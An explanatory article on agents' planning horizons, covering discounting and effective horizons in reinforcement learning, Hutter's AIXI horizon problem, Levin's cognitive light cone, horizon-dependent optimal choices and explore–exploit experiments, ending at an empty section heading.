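# How an agent's planning horizon affects its decisions and its risk-taking

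## What is an agent's planning horizon?

An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future it considers outcomes when choosing what to do. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. Economists use the idea to describe savers and investors, and engineers use it to design controllers. It is also central to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The length of the horizon matters because the benefits and drawbacks of a choice rarely arrive at the same time, so an agent that considers only the next hour will turn down most investments, even very profitable ones.

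In *Agent Design Space*, part of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Poole and Mackworth (2023) define the planning horizon as how far ahead in time an agent plans. They give the example of a dog that runs to its owner when called. The dog gets its reward only when it arrives, so it does not act only for immediate rewards. But it plausibly does nothing for a reward that is months away, whereas people work hard now to get a holiday next year.

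The textbook sorts agents by this measure. A non-planning agent ignores the future. A finite-horizon planner looks ahead a fixed number of stages. For example, a doctor with time for one test before treatment plans two stages, while a myopic agent plans only one. An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead a finite distance that it cannot know beforehand, like a robot travelling to a room with no plans for after it arrives. An infinite-horizon planner plans to keep going forever. The module that keeps a legged robot upright needs an infinite horizon because the robot can fall over at any moment. One machine can combine several of these horizons, so a delivery robot might balance on an infinite horizon, fetch coffee on an indefinite one and schedule its working hours on a finite one.

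### From the dog to a formula

Measuring how far ahead an agent plans requires a model of choice over time. In the standard model, an *agent* is anything that acts on its surroundings, receives some input back, and acts again. The *state* is the situation at a given step. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a self-driving vehicle's position and a patient's health. An *action* is a move available to the agent, such as turning the wheel or choosing a medicine. It changes the state, often partly by chance, so the same action in the same state can lead to different states. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action that scores the immediate result.

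A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the chance of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and the rewards. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the chances for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there, as MIT's course notes *Markov Decision Processes* explain. Rewards come at every step because a single score at the end would be useless for an ongoing process. The agent may never reach the end, as Poole and Mackworth point out in *Decision Processes*, a later part of the textbook.

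The agent then looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, with the highest expected total reward. The total has to be taken over some period, and *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the usual choices.

The simplest planning horizon is a fixed end date T. The agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T, where rₜ is the reward t steps from now, and ignores any later rewards. Its best action can change as the date approaches, even if the state stays the same. For example, if a gardener's lease runs out in twenty years, a fruit tree that needs five years to bear is a sensible purchase in the first year but not in the eighteenth, because the lease would end before the tree bore fruit.

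With a moving window, the agent instead always looks N steps ahead, so the edge of the window moves forward as time passes. A gardener who considers only the next three summers each spring will never plant that tree, even if she stays for fifty years. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, notes that chess programs do something similar to keep the search small, using a rough score for the position at the edge of the window. He also shows that a moving window can make an agent change its mind at every step, so that it keeps planning to collect a prize next time and never does.

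People confuse the fixed date with the moving window because both are given as a single number of steps. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) distinguishes two meanings of a finite horizon H. If H is the length of an episode, the best action may depend on the time left. If H is the depth of planning, the agent makes a new plan at every step and follows the same rule throughout.

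Exponential discounting does away with the edge. The agent counts every future reward, but multiplies its weight by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, for each step of delay:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗ rₜ

and it maximises the expected value of this sum. Without the discount (γ = 1) an endless stream of rewards of 1 would add up to infinity, and so would many other streams, which leaves the agent no way to rank them.

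The choice among these formulas can determine what the agent does. Kaelbling and her co-authors give an example in which the agent chooses one of three routes from a starting state and makes no further decisions. Over five steps, the routes yield total rewards of 6, 0 and 0, so the agent should take the first. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the totals are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so it should take the second. An agent that maximises its average reward per step over an infinite horizon should take the third, which eventually yields 11 per step. The results also depend on the parameters. With a finite horizon of 1,000 steps the agent should take the second route, and with discounting at γ = 0.2 it should take the first.

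### How long is a discounted horizon?

A discounting agent has no last step, but it does have a typical distance of concern, and a short derivation gives it. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at every step for ever. Its discounted total is

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying both sides by γ gives γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is the same series without the leading 1. So S − γS = 1, which gives S = 1/(1−γ).

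With a reward of 1 at every step, the discounted total is 10 when γ = 0.9, the same as for ten undiscounted steps, and 100 when γ = 0.99. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is therefore called the *effective horizon*. If no single reward exceeds 1, no policy can be worth more than this.

The term "effective horizon" can mislead, because rewards beyond it still matter to the agent. The share of the total weight beyond the first h steps is γʰ, so when γ is 0.9, an agent with an effective horizon of ten steps still places about 35% of the weight on later steps. For that reason, some authors use other cut-offs. Hutter uses the number of steps that cover half the weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses the number of steps needed to cover all but a small share ε, which the reader chooses. The table applies these definitions to some common discount factors, with ε set at 1%.

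| γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Steps that hold half the weight | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

All of these are counts of steps, so converting them to clock time requires knowing how long each step lasts. A hundred steps might take a second for a robot's motor controller and a century for a forester who makes one decision a year.

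Economists sometimes justify discounting a reward by the same fraction for each step of delay on the grounds that a reward received sooner can earn interest. *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, mentions this argument and also interprets the discount factor γ as the probability that the process survives each step. Suppose a robot breaks down with probability 1−γ at every step. It collects a reward t steps away only if it is still running by then, which has probability γᵗ. Its expected total reward, with no discounting, is therefore Σ γᵗ rₜ, the same as the discounted total for a robot that never breaks down, and it can expect to run for 1/(1−γ) steps. If γ = 0.9, someone who saw only an agent's choices could not tell whether it would run forever but preferred earlier rewards, or valued rewards equally whenever they came but had a 10% chance of stopping after each step.

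Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that, if γ is read as the probability of surviving each step, a single γ assumes that the risk per step is constant and that the agent knows it exactly. If the agent is unsure of the risk, each step it survives is some evidence that the risk is low, so the discounting changes. For one natural distribution of beliefs about the risk, the weight on a reward at delay t becomes 1/(1+kt), where k is a positive constant. This hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out, much like the discounting psychologists have measured in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons. It can also make an agent reverse its preference as a reward draws near.

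### One word, several horizons

So far "horizon" has meant how far into the future the agent cares about what happens, but writers also use the word in other senses. Suppose the gardener owns her land and plants a walnut tree.

Suppose a woman plants a walnut tree because she wants her grandchildren to sit under it in sixty years. Her *goal horizon* is how far into the future outcomes matter to her, and the discount factor describes this horizon. Her *lookahead depth* is how many steps ahead she works out consequences before she acts, and it is much shorter. She thinks through the stake, the watering and the first frost, then relies on the rule that a walnut that survives its early winters will usually do well.

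She trained under a head gardener who judged each bed at the end of the season and praised or blamed her for that season's work alone. The *optimisation horizon* of her training, meaning the number of later steps whose rewards counted when the training credited an action, was one season. This shaped her habits, but she still cared about the next century.

She measures the trunk each spring, so her *evaluation period*, the time between one check of her results and the next, is a year. Lastly, someone who wants to hire her may ask how big a job she can be trusted with. The answer might be a hedge that takes a skilled worker two days. Those two days correspond to the *task time horizon* that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports for AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes at a set success rate.

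The mathematics of an MDP shows how goal horizon and lookahead depth can differ. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. An agent that already has correct values for the next states can therefore look one step ahead, pick the action with the highest value, and act optimally for a future thousands of steps long. But those values have to be calculated first. The standard method, value iteration, starts from a guess and adds one step of lookahead in each round, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Chen, Chi and their co-authors show that the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and a starting guess of zero, about 460 rounds are enough to bring every value within 1 of the truth. After that, the agent needs to look only one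 step ahead, much as the gardener can follow a rule about early winters that other people learned by watching walnuts grow.

An agent can also have a deep lookahead and a short goal horizon. A tenant with three years left on his lease can forecast the walnut's growth over thirty years as accurately as the owner can, but he has no reason to plant it. Someone who concluded from this that he can't think ahead would be confusing his goal horizon with his lookahead depth.

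An agent may also evaluate its results over a period much shorter than the time to its goal. Benartzi and Thaler studied investors who save for distant goals such as retirement but check their portfolios often, and who feel losses more keenly than gains. In their simulations, the historical gap between the returns on shares and bonds is about what one would expect if such investors evaluated their portfolios once a year. The investors seem to choose as if their time horizon were about a year, even though they are saving for something much later.

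Unlike the other horizons, the task time horizon measures what a system can finish, not what it cares about or foresees. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on AI agents built from language models, distinguishes it from the horizon of a task, which is the number of successive decisions the task requires, whoever attempts it. The survey also distinguishes both from the amount of text a model can attend to at once and from whether a system keeps information between sessions. A system might have a large memory but never face a long task, or it might get through a long task with a small memory because the surrounding software keeps summarising the work so far.

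### Can theory pick the horizon?

Each formula above contains a number, T, N or γ, that has to be chosen. A gardener with a lease can take it from the contract, but nothing fixes it in the setting Marcus Hutter studied. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter wanted a theory with no adjustable settings, and he concluded that the choice of horizon was its "only significant arbitrariness". He examined the possible horizons in turn.

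A fixed horizon is correct if the designer knows how long the agent will run. Usually the designer doesn't know this, because people run a system longer if they like what it produces.

Hutter argues that discounting only replaces an arbitrary horizon with an arbitrary γ, because 1/(1−γ) is also a time scale. He adds in the 2006 paper that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, five steps are enough for noughts and crosses but too few for chess.

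He then considered a horizon that grows with the agent's age. If a reward in cycle k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), an agent in cycle k always has half of its remaining weight on the next k cycles. Hutter found some appeal in having no fixed time scale, and remarked that people aged k do not usually plan for more than perhaps the next k years. But the rate of growth is still a choice, and he was uncomfortable with limiting an ideal agent's foresight from the outset. Of the discounts, he preferred an extreme version in which the weight of cycle k depends on the length of the shortest program that outputs k. This makes the horizon grow faster than any function a computer could calculate.

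The remaining case is an infinite horizon with no discounting. Hutter identified a problem with it under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". Imagine an agent that can take k² days of holiday after k days of unbroken work, so 10 days of work allow 100 days of holiday. It earns 1 for each day of holiday and nothing while it works. If the agent lives 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and then rest for 100. Repeatedly working two days and resting four would earn only about 73. A longer life makes a longer first stint of work worthwhile. With an infinite life, there is always a reason to work a little longer before stopping, so despite the heading, the agent never takes a holiday, and its total reward is zero, the worst possible result. Ranking plans by their average reward per step does not help in general, because the average over an infinite life is unaffected by anything the agent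 does in its first million steps.

The example depends on an environment in which the payoff for an action can lie arbitrarily far away. Hutter suspected, without proof, that an infinite horizon would behave properly in milder environments. He was also unsure how much the question mattered. He thought any sufficiently large and simply described number might do, or the horizon might turn out to be a central problem for planning in any AI system. Later work on agents of this kind has not needed to settle the question. Leike's thesis treats a finite horizon as a discount that drops to zero after a certain step, which puts all these options into one notation without choosing between them. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from geometric discounting to any discount sequence that fades faster than a geometric one, and leaves the choice of sequence to whoever sets up the agent.

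## What is a cognitive light cone?

Calculating a planning horizon with the formulas above requires knowing the agent's possible actions, the length of a step and the reward for each result. Nobody can specify these for a tick, let alone for a patch of frog skin. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, the biologist Michael Levin (2019) proposed a rougher description that doesn't need them and covers space as well as time. He argued that an agent extends as far as the events it can measure, model and try to affect. The furthest of these events, in space and in time, mark the edge of its *cognitive light cone*. This description doesn't depend on what the agent is made of, so Levin hopes to compare animals, swarms, single cells and robots on one chart.

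Levin counts a system as having a goal if it compares its current state with a preferred one, acts to reduce the difference, and gets back to the preferred state after a disturbance, whether or not it is aware of anything. A thermostat has a goal in this sense because it measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set point, and runs the heater until the two match.

The cone is a shape on a chart with the agent at the centre. Time runs up the page, and the width represents all three dimensions of space. Remembered events lie below the centre and anticipated events above it. A wider cone means that the agent tries to change events farther away.

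The name comes from relativity. If someone switches on a lamp, its light has spread 300,000 kilometres after one second and 600,000 after two. Nothing travels faster than light, so every event that the switch can influence lies inside a cone that widens with time. Another cone, opening towards the past, contains every event that could have influenced the person at the switch. In the talk *TAME video my recording trimmed*, Levin explains that he borrowed the name because his cone is also a boundary, since an agent cannot adopt a goal outside it.

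The likeness doesn't go much further. The speed of light fixes the cone in physics, which is the same for everyone and widens the further ahead one looks, whereas Levin's cone differs between agents and can change within a lifetime. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) drew it more like two cones joined at the base. It is widest at the present and narrows in both directions, because older memories are less reliable and longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Levin's cone also doesn't limit cause and effect. A dog's bark might start a chain of events that reaches the next town by evening, but the dog can't have wanted that. In 2019, Levin left open how much of the physics carries over, and suggested the speed at which information crosses an agent's body as one quantity to explore.

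### The tick, the dog and the human

Levin's standard examples are a tick, a dog and a human. As far as anyone knows, a tick has almost no memory and hardly anticipates anything. It follows the concentration of a chemical, butyrate, in its immediate surroundings, so its cone covers only a small region around its body.

A dog remembers a good deal, but it plans only a short way ahead and cares only about its own neighbourhood. Levin thinks it is impossible to get a dog to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks.

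Human cognitive light cones vary a lot. Levin puts human memory at roughly a hundred years and anticipation at decades. Some people work on problems that affect the whole planet, and a few are troubled that the sun will burn out in billions of years. He argues that a horizon longer than one's own life changes which goals make sense. A fish looks only a short time ahead and usually survives that long, so it can succeed at surviving. A person can work out that they will eventually die, which gives them a reason to put other goals ahead of survival.

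### How cells come to share a goal

Levin also wanted to explain how large cones grew out of small ones. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe a single cell's goals as spanning micrometres, with memory and anticipation spanning minutes. Groups of cells can pursue much larger goals. If an axolotl (a kind of salamander) loses a limb, the remaining cells rebuild it from wherever it was cut and stop when the limb is complete.

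They can also reach the same result from unusual starting points. When experimenters rearranged tadpoles' faces so that the eyes and jaws started in the wrong places, the organs moved along paths they don't normally take and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog face. In newts, eight to ten cells normally form the wall of a kidney tubule. When researchers made the cells enormous, a single cell bent around on itself and left the same opening in the middle. No single cell needs a representation of the face or tubule, so Levin assigns these goals to the group.

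His explanation centres on *gap junctions*, channels that connect the inside of one cell directly to the inside of the next. An agent that pursues a goal has to measure the present state, compare it with a stored one, and act on the difference. A network of connected cells can measure a wider area, store more and reshape larger structures than one cell can. Gap junctions also remove information about where a signal came from. If a chemical signal arrives at a cell's outer surface, the cell can treat it as coming from outside. But if a neighbour is injured and calcium flows in through a gap junction, the cell can't tell whose injury it was and responds as if the injury were its own. In the talk, Levin argues that connected cells therefore can't keep separate selves and can hardly avoid cooperating, since the effects of whatever one does to its neighbour reach it within seconds.

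Flatworms provide the best evidence that a group of cells stores a target. Levin reports that researchers produced permanently two-headed worms by changing the electrical state of flatworm tissue, without editing any genes. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, add that the electrical pattern corresponds to the number of heads the worm will grow if injured, which can differ from the number it has now. It's hard to describe that pattern without referring to a state the tissue will build.

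Good experimental evidence shows that groups of cells reach the same anatomy by different routes, and that their electrical state affects what they build. The idea that gap junctions merge small selves into a larger one is an interpretation, and Levin introduces his account of the mechanism as partly speculation. He also hypothesizes that cells joined up during evolution because connected cells gather more information and meet fewer surprises. In 2019, he proposed a test. If he is right, it should be possible to make a single-celled organism form something like a body by forcing it to produce the right electrical proteins and gap junctions.

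### Cancer as a smaller self

On this account, cancer is the same process in reverse. Healthy cells maintain a body for up to a century, far longer than many of them live. A cell that loses its gap junctions stops receiving the signals that keep it doing this work. Levin argues that the boundary of its self then shrinks to the cell's own surface, and it goes back to what its single-celled ancestors did, dividing as often as possible and moving to wherever conditions are best. Its time horizon also shrinks, from decades to perhaps a year, because the tumour may kill the host and itself that quickly. He stresses that cancer cells are no more selfish than healthy ones, because a healthy cell also looks after a self, which is the whole body.

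Several experiments support the claim about signals. Plastic barriers between cells cause tumours, but the same plastic powdered does not, which suggests that the separation matters more than the chemistry. Drugs that block gap junctions also cause tumours. In genetically normal tadpoles, researchers turned ordinary pigment cells into something like spreading melanoma just by reducing the voltage across the membranes of a particular group of cells. Increasing the voltage prevented tumours that human cancer genes would normally have caused.

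The part about time has much less evidence behind it. None of these experiments tests whether a cell anticipates anything, and a tumour that kills within a year need not contain cells that look a year ahead. A healthy liver cell presumably doesn't foresee the next forty years either, and Levin assigns that long horizon to the collective. A biologist who avoids all talk of goals could say that neighbouring cells normally send signals that restrain division, and that an isolated cell no longer receives them. Both accounts predict tumours when communication fails. Levin would choose between them by whether they lead to new results in the laboratory, and his does suggest treating cancer by reconnecting the cells to their neighbours instead of killing them.

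### Later versions

The 2022 framework, usually shortened to TAME, keeps the cone and adds a rule for deciding when to attribute a goal to a system: try several ways of dealing with the system and see which gives the most prediction and control for the least effort. For example, people train a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts by offering it rewards, which works because the pigeon learns and has preferences. In theory, they could wire up its neurons individually instead, with more effort. Levin also ties the cone to stress, which he defines as a system's response to the gap between its present state and its set point. To find an agent's cone, one asks how large and how distant a problem can still stress it.

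Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) build on this in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*. They define care as concern for the relief of stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify and seek that relief. They then give each agent a physical cone, which contains the states it could reach, and a care cone, which contains the states that matter to it. An agent may care about something too distant for it ever to affect, or be indifferent to something within easy reach. Their largest example is the Buddhist bodhisattva, who vows to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. They propose that people judge their duties towards unfamiliar beings, including artificial ones, partly by how much those beings can care about others.

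Chis-Ciure and Levin wanted a number. They describe a problem by its possible states, the available moves, the forbidden moves, a way of scoring states, and a horizon H, which is how many steps ahead the system looks. They then compare the system with one that moves at random under the same rules:

K = log₁₀(cost of random search / cost of the agent's search)

For example, if an amoeba uses 10 units of energy to reach food and random wandering uses 1,000 on average, the ratio is 100 and K is 2. In models of an amoeba following a chemical trail and of a flatworm regrowing its head, Chis-Ciure and Levin find that the organisms search between 200 and 10²¹ times as efficiently as random search, so K ranges from about 2.3 to 21.

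The upper figure is less surprising given that it compares the flatworms with random search. The flatworms were in a barium solution, which destroys their heads. They changed the activity of a handful of genes, out of tens of thousands, and grew new heads that tolerate barium. There are more than 10¹⁹ ways to pick five genes from 20,000, so an animal that tried combinations at random would practically never finish, and almost any sensible shortcut gives an enormous K. The authors acknowledge that K is only as good as its random baseline.

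In the definition of the problem, H is the lookahead depth from the previous section, and K is the efficiency of the search given that depth. Neither measures the size of a cone, which is the distance at which outcomes stop mattering to the agent. A chess program, for example, can search very efficiently for a goal that lies entirely within one game.

The 2026 paper applies the cone to machines. Pezzulo and Levin argue that evolution has kept widening the range over which organisms predict and control their surroundings, and they list five features of living things that engineers might copy. One is that parts at every scale have some autonomy. In 2019, Levin predicted that adaptive robots would need parts with their own goals, and that such parts would sometimes defect, as cancer cells do. He thinks today's robots don't get cancer and aren't very adaptable because their parts lack such goals.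 These are proposals for research. The paper discloses that a company working on biologically inspired AI sponsors research in Levin's laboratory.

### Caring, predicting and succeeding

The tenant from the previous section can forecast a walnut tree's growth over thirty years but has only three years left on his lease. The 2019 diagram extends as far as an agent can predict, which suggests that his cone is thirty years tall. In 2022 Levin clarified that the cone shows the size of an agent's goals, not the range of its senses. This is much closer to a goal horizon and suggests a height of three years. But prediction still affects the cone's shape, because the 2022 diagram fades towards the future as forecasts get worse.

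Levin usually describes the cone as containing the goals an agent is *capable* of pursuing. The tenant could care about the tree's state in thirty years if he owned the land, so on this reading his cone is as large as the owner's, even though only the owner plants the tree. The cone is then an upper limit on how far ahead an agent's goals can reach, and it doesn't predict whether either of them will plant a sapling.

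The papers also disagree about whether a goal counts if the agent can't achieve it. The 2019 definition placed the cone's edge at the most distant events that an agent can measure and tries to regulate. Doctor and his co-authors would include events the agent can never affect, whereas Chis-Ciure and Levin define the cone by the scale of the goals that a system reliably achieves. Someone who campaigns for world peace has a vast cone if trying is enough, but a far smaller one if only reliable success counts.

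A single outline can represent goals of different reach. A woman who follows this week's news from around the world, but thinks decades ahead only about her family, would have an outline with a broad base for the news and a tall, narrow spire for her family. However, the outline doesn't show how much she cares about each thing inside it. Her own lunch and that of a stranger at the next table occupy almost the same spot, although she may care about them very differently. Levin gives an animal, its organs and its cells separate outlines, which accounts for conflicts between a body and its parts but not for conflicts among one person's goals.

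He does not object to adding more axes. Pezzulo and Levin now call the cone multidimensional and add the number of ways an agent can reach its goals, the complexity of its problems and the range of others it cares about. They note that these need not increase together. A honey bee, for example, may navigate over a fairly large area while looking only a short way ahead in time. This version is more realistic but loses much of the original appeal, because a bee and a dog can no longer be ranked by a single size.

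Nobody seems to have measured a cognitive light cone. In 2019 Levin called the scheme "semi-quantitative" and said the diagrams still needed to be filled in with data from real organisms and AI agents. The estimates for dogs are rough and presumably don't come from experiments on dogs. Levin gives the dog's limit as two weeks in one part of the 2019 paper and a month in another, while Doctor and colleagues put it at about two months and a hundred miles.

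### What does the cone add to a discount factor?

One could get a similar picture by adding space to a discount factor. Suppose an agent multiplies the weight of a reward by γ for each day of delay and by another factor, δ, for each kilometre of distance. A reward t days and d kilometres away then has the weight γᵗδᵈ. The weight is exactly 1% wherever

t · ln(1/γ) + d · ln(1/δ) = ln 100

and this is the equation of a straight line. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.9, the line runs from an event on the spot in about 458 days to an event today about 44 kilometres away. Drawn on both sides of the agent, it encloses a triangle that is widest at the present and narrows to a point in the future, much like the upper half of Levin's 2022 diagram.

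Even the dog's apparent cut-off at two weeks could come from ordinary discounting. If a dog discounts by 0.99 per minute, its effective horizon is 100 minutes, and a reward two weeks away counts for about 10⁻⁸⁸ as much as an immediate one. The two theories still differ in principle, because a discounting agent will wait any length of time for a large enough reward, whereas Levin holds that no reward could make a dog care about something its mind cannot represent.

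Besides space, the cone adds memory, which plays no part in a discounted sum of future rewards. It also comes with a theory of why horizons grow and shrink, while γ is usually a number that someone supplies. The cone has no weights, however, so it may show that both this summer's beans and next century's walnuts can matter to a gardener, but not which she should plant if she has room for only one.

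### Do cells have goals at all?

Many philosophers and biologists object to this use of words like "goal" and "memory". In Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin writes that cognition extends down to molecules, and points to learning in small networks of chemicals.

Levin answers the objection that thermostats don't really want anything by arguing that human goals evolved gradually from something simpler, so minimal versions of them must exist, and a feedback loop is a good candidate. He rejects a sharp line between real goals and mere physics, partly because engineers can now build hybrids of living tissue and machinery in any proportion. But he doesn't attribute minds to everything. A thermos keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but thermodynamics explains this completely, so nobody needs to say that the thermos knows which is which.

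In a laboratory, it is reasonable to say that a system has a goal to the extent that an observer finds it useful to attribute one. But the cone then depends partly on the observer, so two competent researchers could draw different cones for the same tissue. Levin accepts that such judgements are relative to the observer and open to revision.

Chis-Ciure and Levin respond to three published critics. One of them, Fred Adams, argues that Levin's side stretches words such as "learning" and "decision" into metaphors. For Adams, genuine cognition requires representations that are about something, present it under one description rather than another, and can be wrong. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with the flatworm, whose electrical pattern is about a body that doesn't exist yet, and with cases in which tissue seems to misread such a pattern and grows abnormally. This is a fair answer to the requirement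 that representations be about something, but it is less convincing on the requirement about description. Someone can want to meet the mayor without wanting to meet their own neighbour, unaware that the two are the same woman, and it's unclear what the equivalent would be for a flatworm's tissue.

Carrie Figdor objects that biologists identify a function by its evolutionary history and by the structures that carry it out, so they can't freely extend the word "memory" from one branch of life to another. The reply is that observers can't see any mind directly, including another person's, and that calling something a memory means claiming that the tools for studying memory will work on it. Figdor could accept that the tools work and still deny that a cell and a brain have the same capacity.

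Loy and colleagues reviewed a century of experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms, including bacteria and slime moulds, and found clear limitations and at least some results that other laboratories could not replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin largely concede that such experiments are difficult and welcome the correction, but they remain optimistic about the field. The outcome of this dispute matters for the cones that Levin draws for cells and tissues, but not for those of the dog and the human, since hardly anyone doubts that dogs and humans have goals.

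## How does the length of the horizon change which action is best?

A longer horizon often makes an agent more patient. Typically, an agent starts to prefer large late rewards over small early ones once its horizon reaches a certain length, and any agent with a longer horizon does the same. Some problems don't follow this pattern, even when the rewards and the agent's beliefs are held fixed.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example of each kind. In the example that fits the pattern, an agent at a fork can turn left and receive 10 at once, or turn right towards a jackpot. The values in the paper's table correspond to a jackpot of 200 four steps later, which is worth 200γ⁴ at the fork. This is more than 10 for any agent with γ above about 0.47, so those agents should turn right.

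At their other fork, the left branch also pays 10 at once. The right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted value is

0 + 50γ − 50γ²

The right branch is better if it is worth more than 10, which means γ(1−γ) > 0.2. That holds only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72, or effective horizons between about 1.4 and 3.6 steps. The right branch is worth 4.5 when γ = 0.1, 12.5 when γ = 0.5, and 4.5 when γ = 0.9.

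Agents with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 should therefore both turn left, the first because it gives little weight to the gain of 50, and the second because it gives a lot of weight to the gain but almost as much to the loss that follows. Only an agent in between should turn right, because it counts the gain and largely ignores the loss. With a fixed end date, the agent should likewise turn left if it counts one step, right if it counts two, and left again if it counts three. A mine that makes a lot of money and then costs as much to clean up is an example of such a gain followed by a loss.

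We can often tell in advance how many times the best branch could switch by subtracting the left branch's rewards from the right branch's at each step. Descartes' rule of signs implies that the best branch can switch at most as many times as these differences change sign. At the second fork, the differences are −10, +50 and −50, so the best branch can switch at most twice. At the jackpot fork, they are −10, 0, 0, 0 and +200, so it can switch at most once. The simple picture of patience is therefore correct when an agent gives something up now and only gains from it later, but it can fail when further losses follow the gains.

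The best action can switch any number of times as the horizon lengthens. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) constructs problems with a single choice between two actions. One action pays 1 and ends the process. The other pays a series of rewards whose discounted total is a polynomial in the discount factor γ. A long enough series can make this total cross 1 at any chosen values of γ. In one example, the best action switches at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. These rewards are contrived, but they show that knowing which of two agents has the longer horizon isn't enough to work out which should take a given action.

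The layout of the rewards also affects which horizon works best for a program that is still learning. Samiei and colleagues trained programs to collect 40 rewards scattered around two points on a grid, and scored them by what they actually collected. Of the ten discount factors they tried, the best had an effective horizon of about 16 steps when the rewards were close together and about 32 when they were more spread out. Longer horizons also did better when there were fewer rewards. The study used small grids and one learning method, so these exact numbers probably don't carry over to other tasks.

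### When is it worth trying something new?

An agent's horizon also affects how valuable information is to it. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.5 a round. A second machine either pays 1 every round or never pays. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the second machine pays, and one try will show whether it does.

The new machine's expected payment on the first try is 0.1, so trying it costs 0.4 compared with the familiar machine. If it turns out to be good, the agent gains an extra 0.5 in every later round. With N rounds to go, including the trial, the agent should try it if

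0.1 × 0.5 × (N − 1) > 0.4

which means N > 9. With nine rounds left, the agent breaks even. With ten, a trial brings the expected total to 5.05 instead of 5, and with a hundred, to 54.55 instead of 50. The calculation for a discounting agent gives a threshold of γ = 8/9, which is an effective horizon of exactly nine rounds.

The *Gittins index*, named after the statistician John Gittins, expresses the value of an uncertain option as a price. Imagine offering the agent a fixed payment λ every round. It can take λ for ever, or it can try the option and go back to λ whenever it likes. The index is the λ at which it doesn't mind which. If p is the probability that the new machine is good, trying it is worth p/(1−γ) + (1−p)γλ/(1−γ), while taking the payment throughout is worth λ/(1−γ). Setting these equal gives

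λ = p / (1 − (1−p)γ)

With p = 0.1, the index is 0.1 for an agent that cares only about the present round, 0.18 when γ = 0.5, 0.53 when γ = 0.9 and 0.92 when γ = 0.99. An agent with a long enough horizon should prefer this machine, which is probably a dud, to one that reliably pays 0.9. A longer horizon also gives the agent more reason to keep its options open, because the right to switch is more valuable.

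Gittins proved that when an agent has several independent options, each of which changes only when used, it maximises its expected total discounted reward by always using the option with the highest index. This holds if the agent discounts by a constant γ and has no end date. The agent can therefore calculate each option's index separately, without considering every possible order in which to try the options. The rule can fail with a fixed end date, because information becomes less valuable as the rounds run out.

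Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, tested whether people respond to the horizon in this way. In their "horizon task", participants choose between two slot machines with different, unknown average payouts. Individual payouts vary around the average with a standard deviation of 8 points. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* explains that each game lasts 5 or 10 rounds and that the experimenters dictate the first four choices, which leaves participants either one free choice or six. According to *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, the experimenters compare these two cases because participants can use what they learn from their first free choice only if they have more choices left.

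The dictated choices control what participants know. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* describes two versions. In one, participants see one payout from the first machine and three from the second. The measure of *directed exploration*, which means seeking information on purpose, is how much more often they pick the less familiar machine when they have six choices left than when they have one. In the other version, they see two payouts from each machine, so neither offers more information. The measure of *random exploration* is how much more often they pick the apparently worse machine when they have more choices left. Comparing long games with short ones also accounts for people who always like or always avoid unfamiliar options.

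Both kinds of exploration increased with the longer horizon. Wilson and colleagues concluded that people explore by controlling both how much information they seek and how variable their choices are. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* reports a similar effect in a different game. When participants had more choices to make, they chose the high-value option less often and the novel and low-value options more often.

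The slot-machine calculation predicts the increase in information seeking. The increase in random choice is harder to justify, because an agent that could calculate the value of every choice would have no reason to choose at random. Choosing at random may be an easier substitute for a calculation that people can't do in their heads. The two kinds of exploration seem to be separate, since how steeply people discount future rewards correlates only with information seeking. The effect of the horizon may differ between species. Rats in a maze version of the task also sought information, but they responded to the horizon in the opposite direction from humans.

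### Cooperation and the last round
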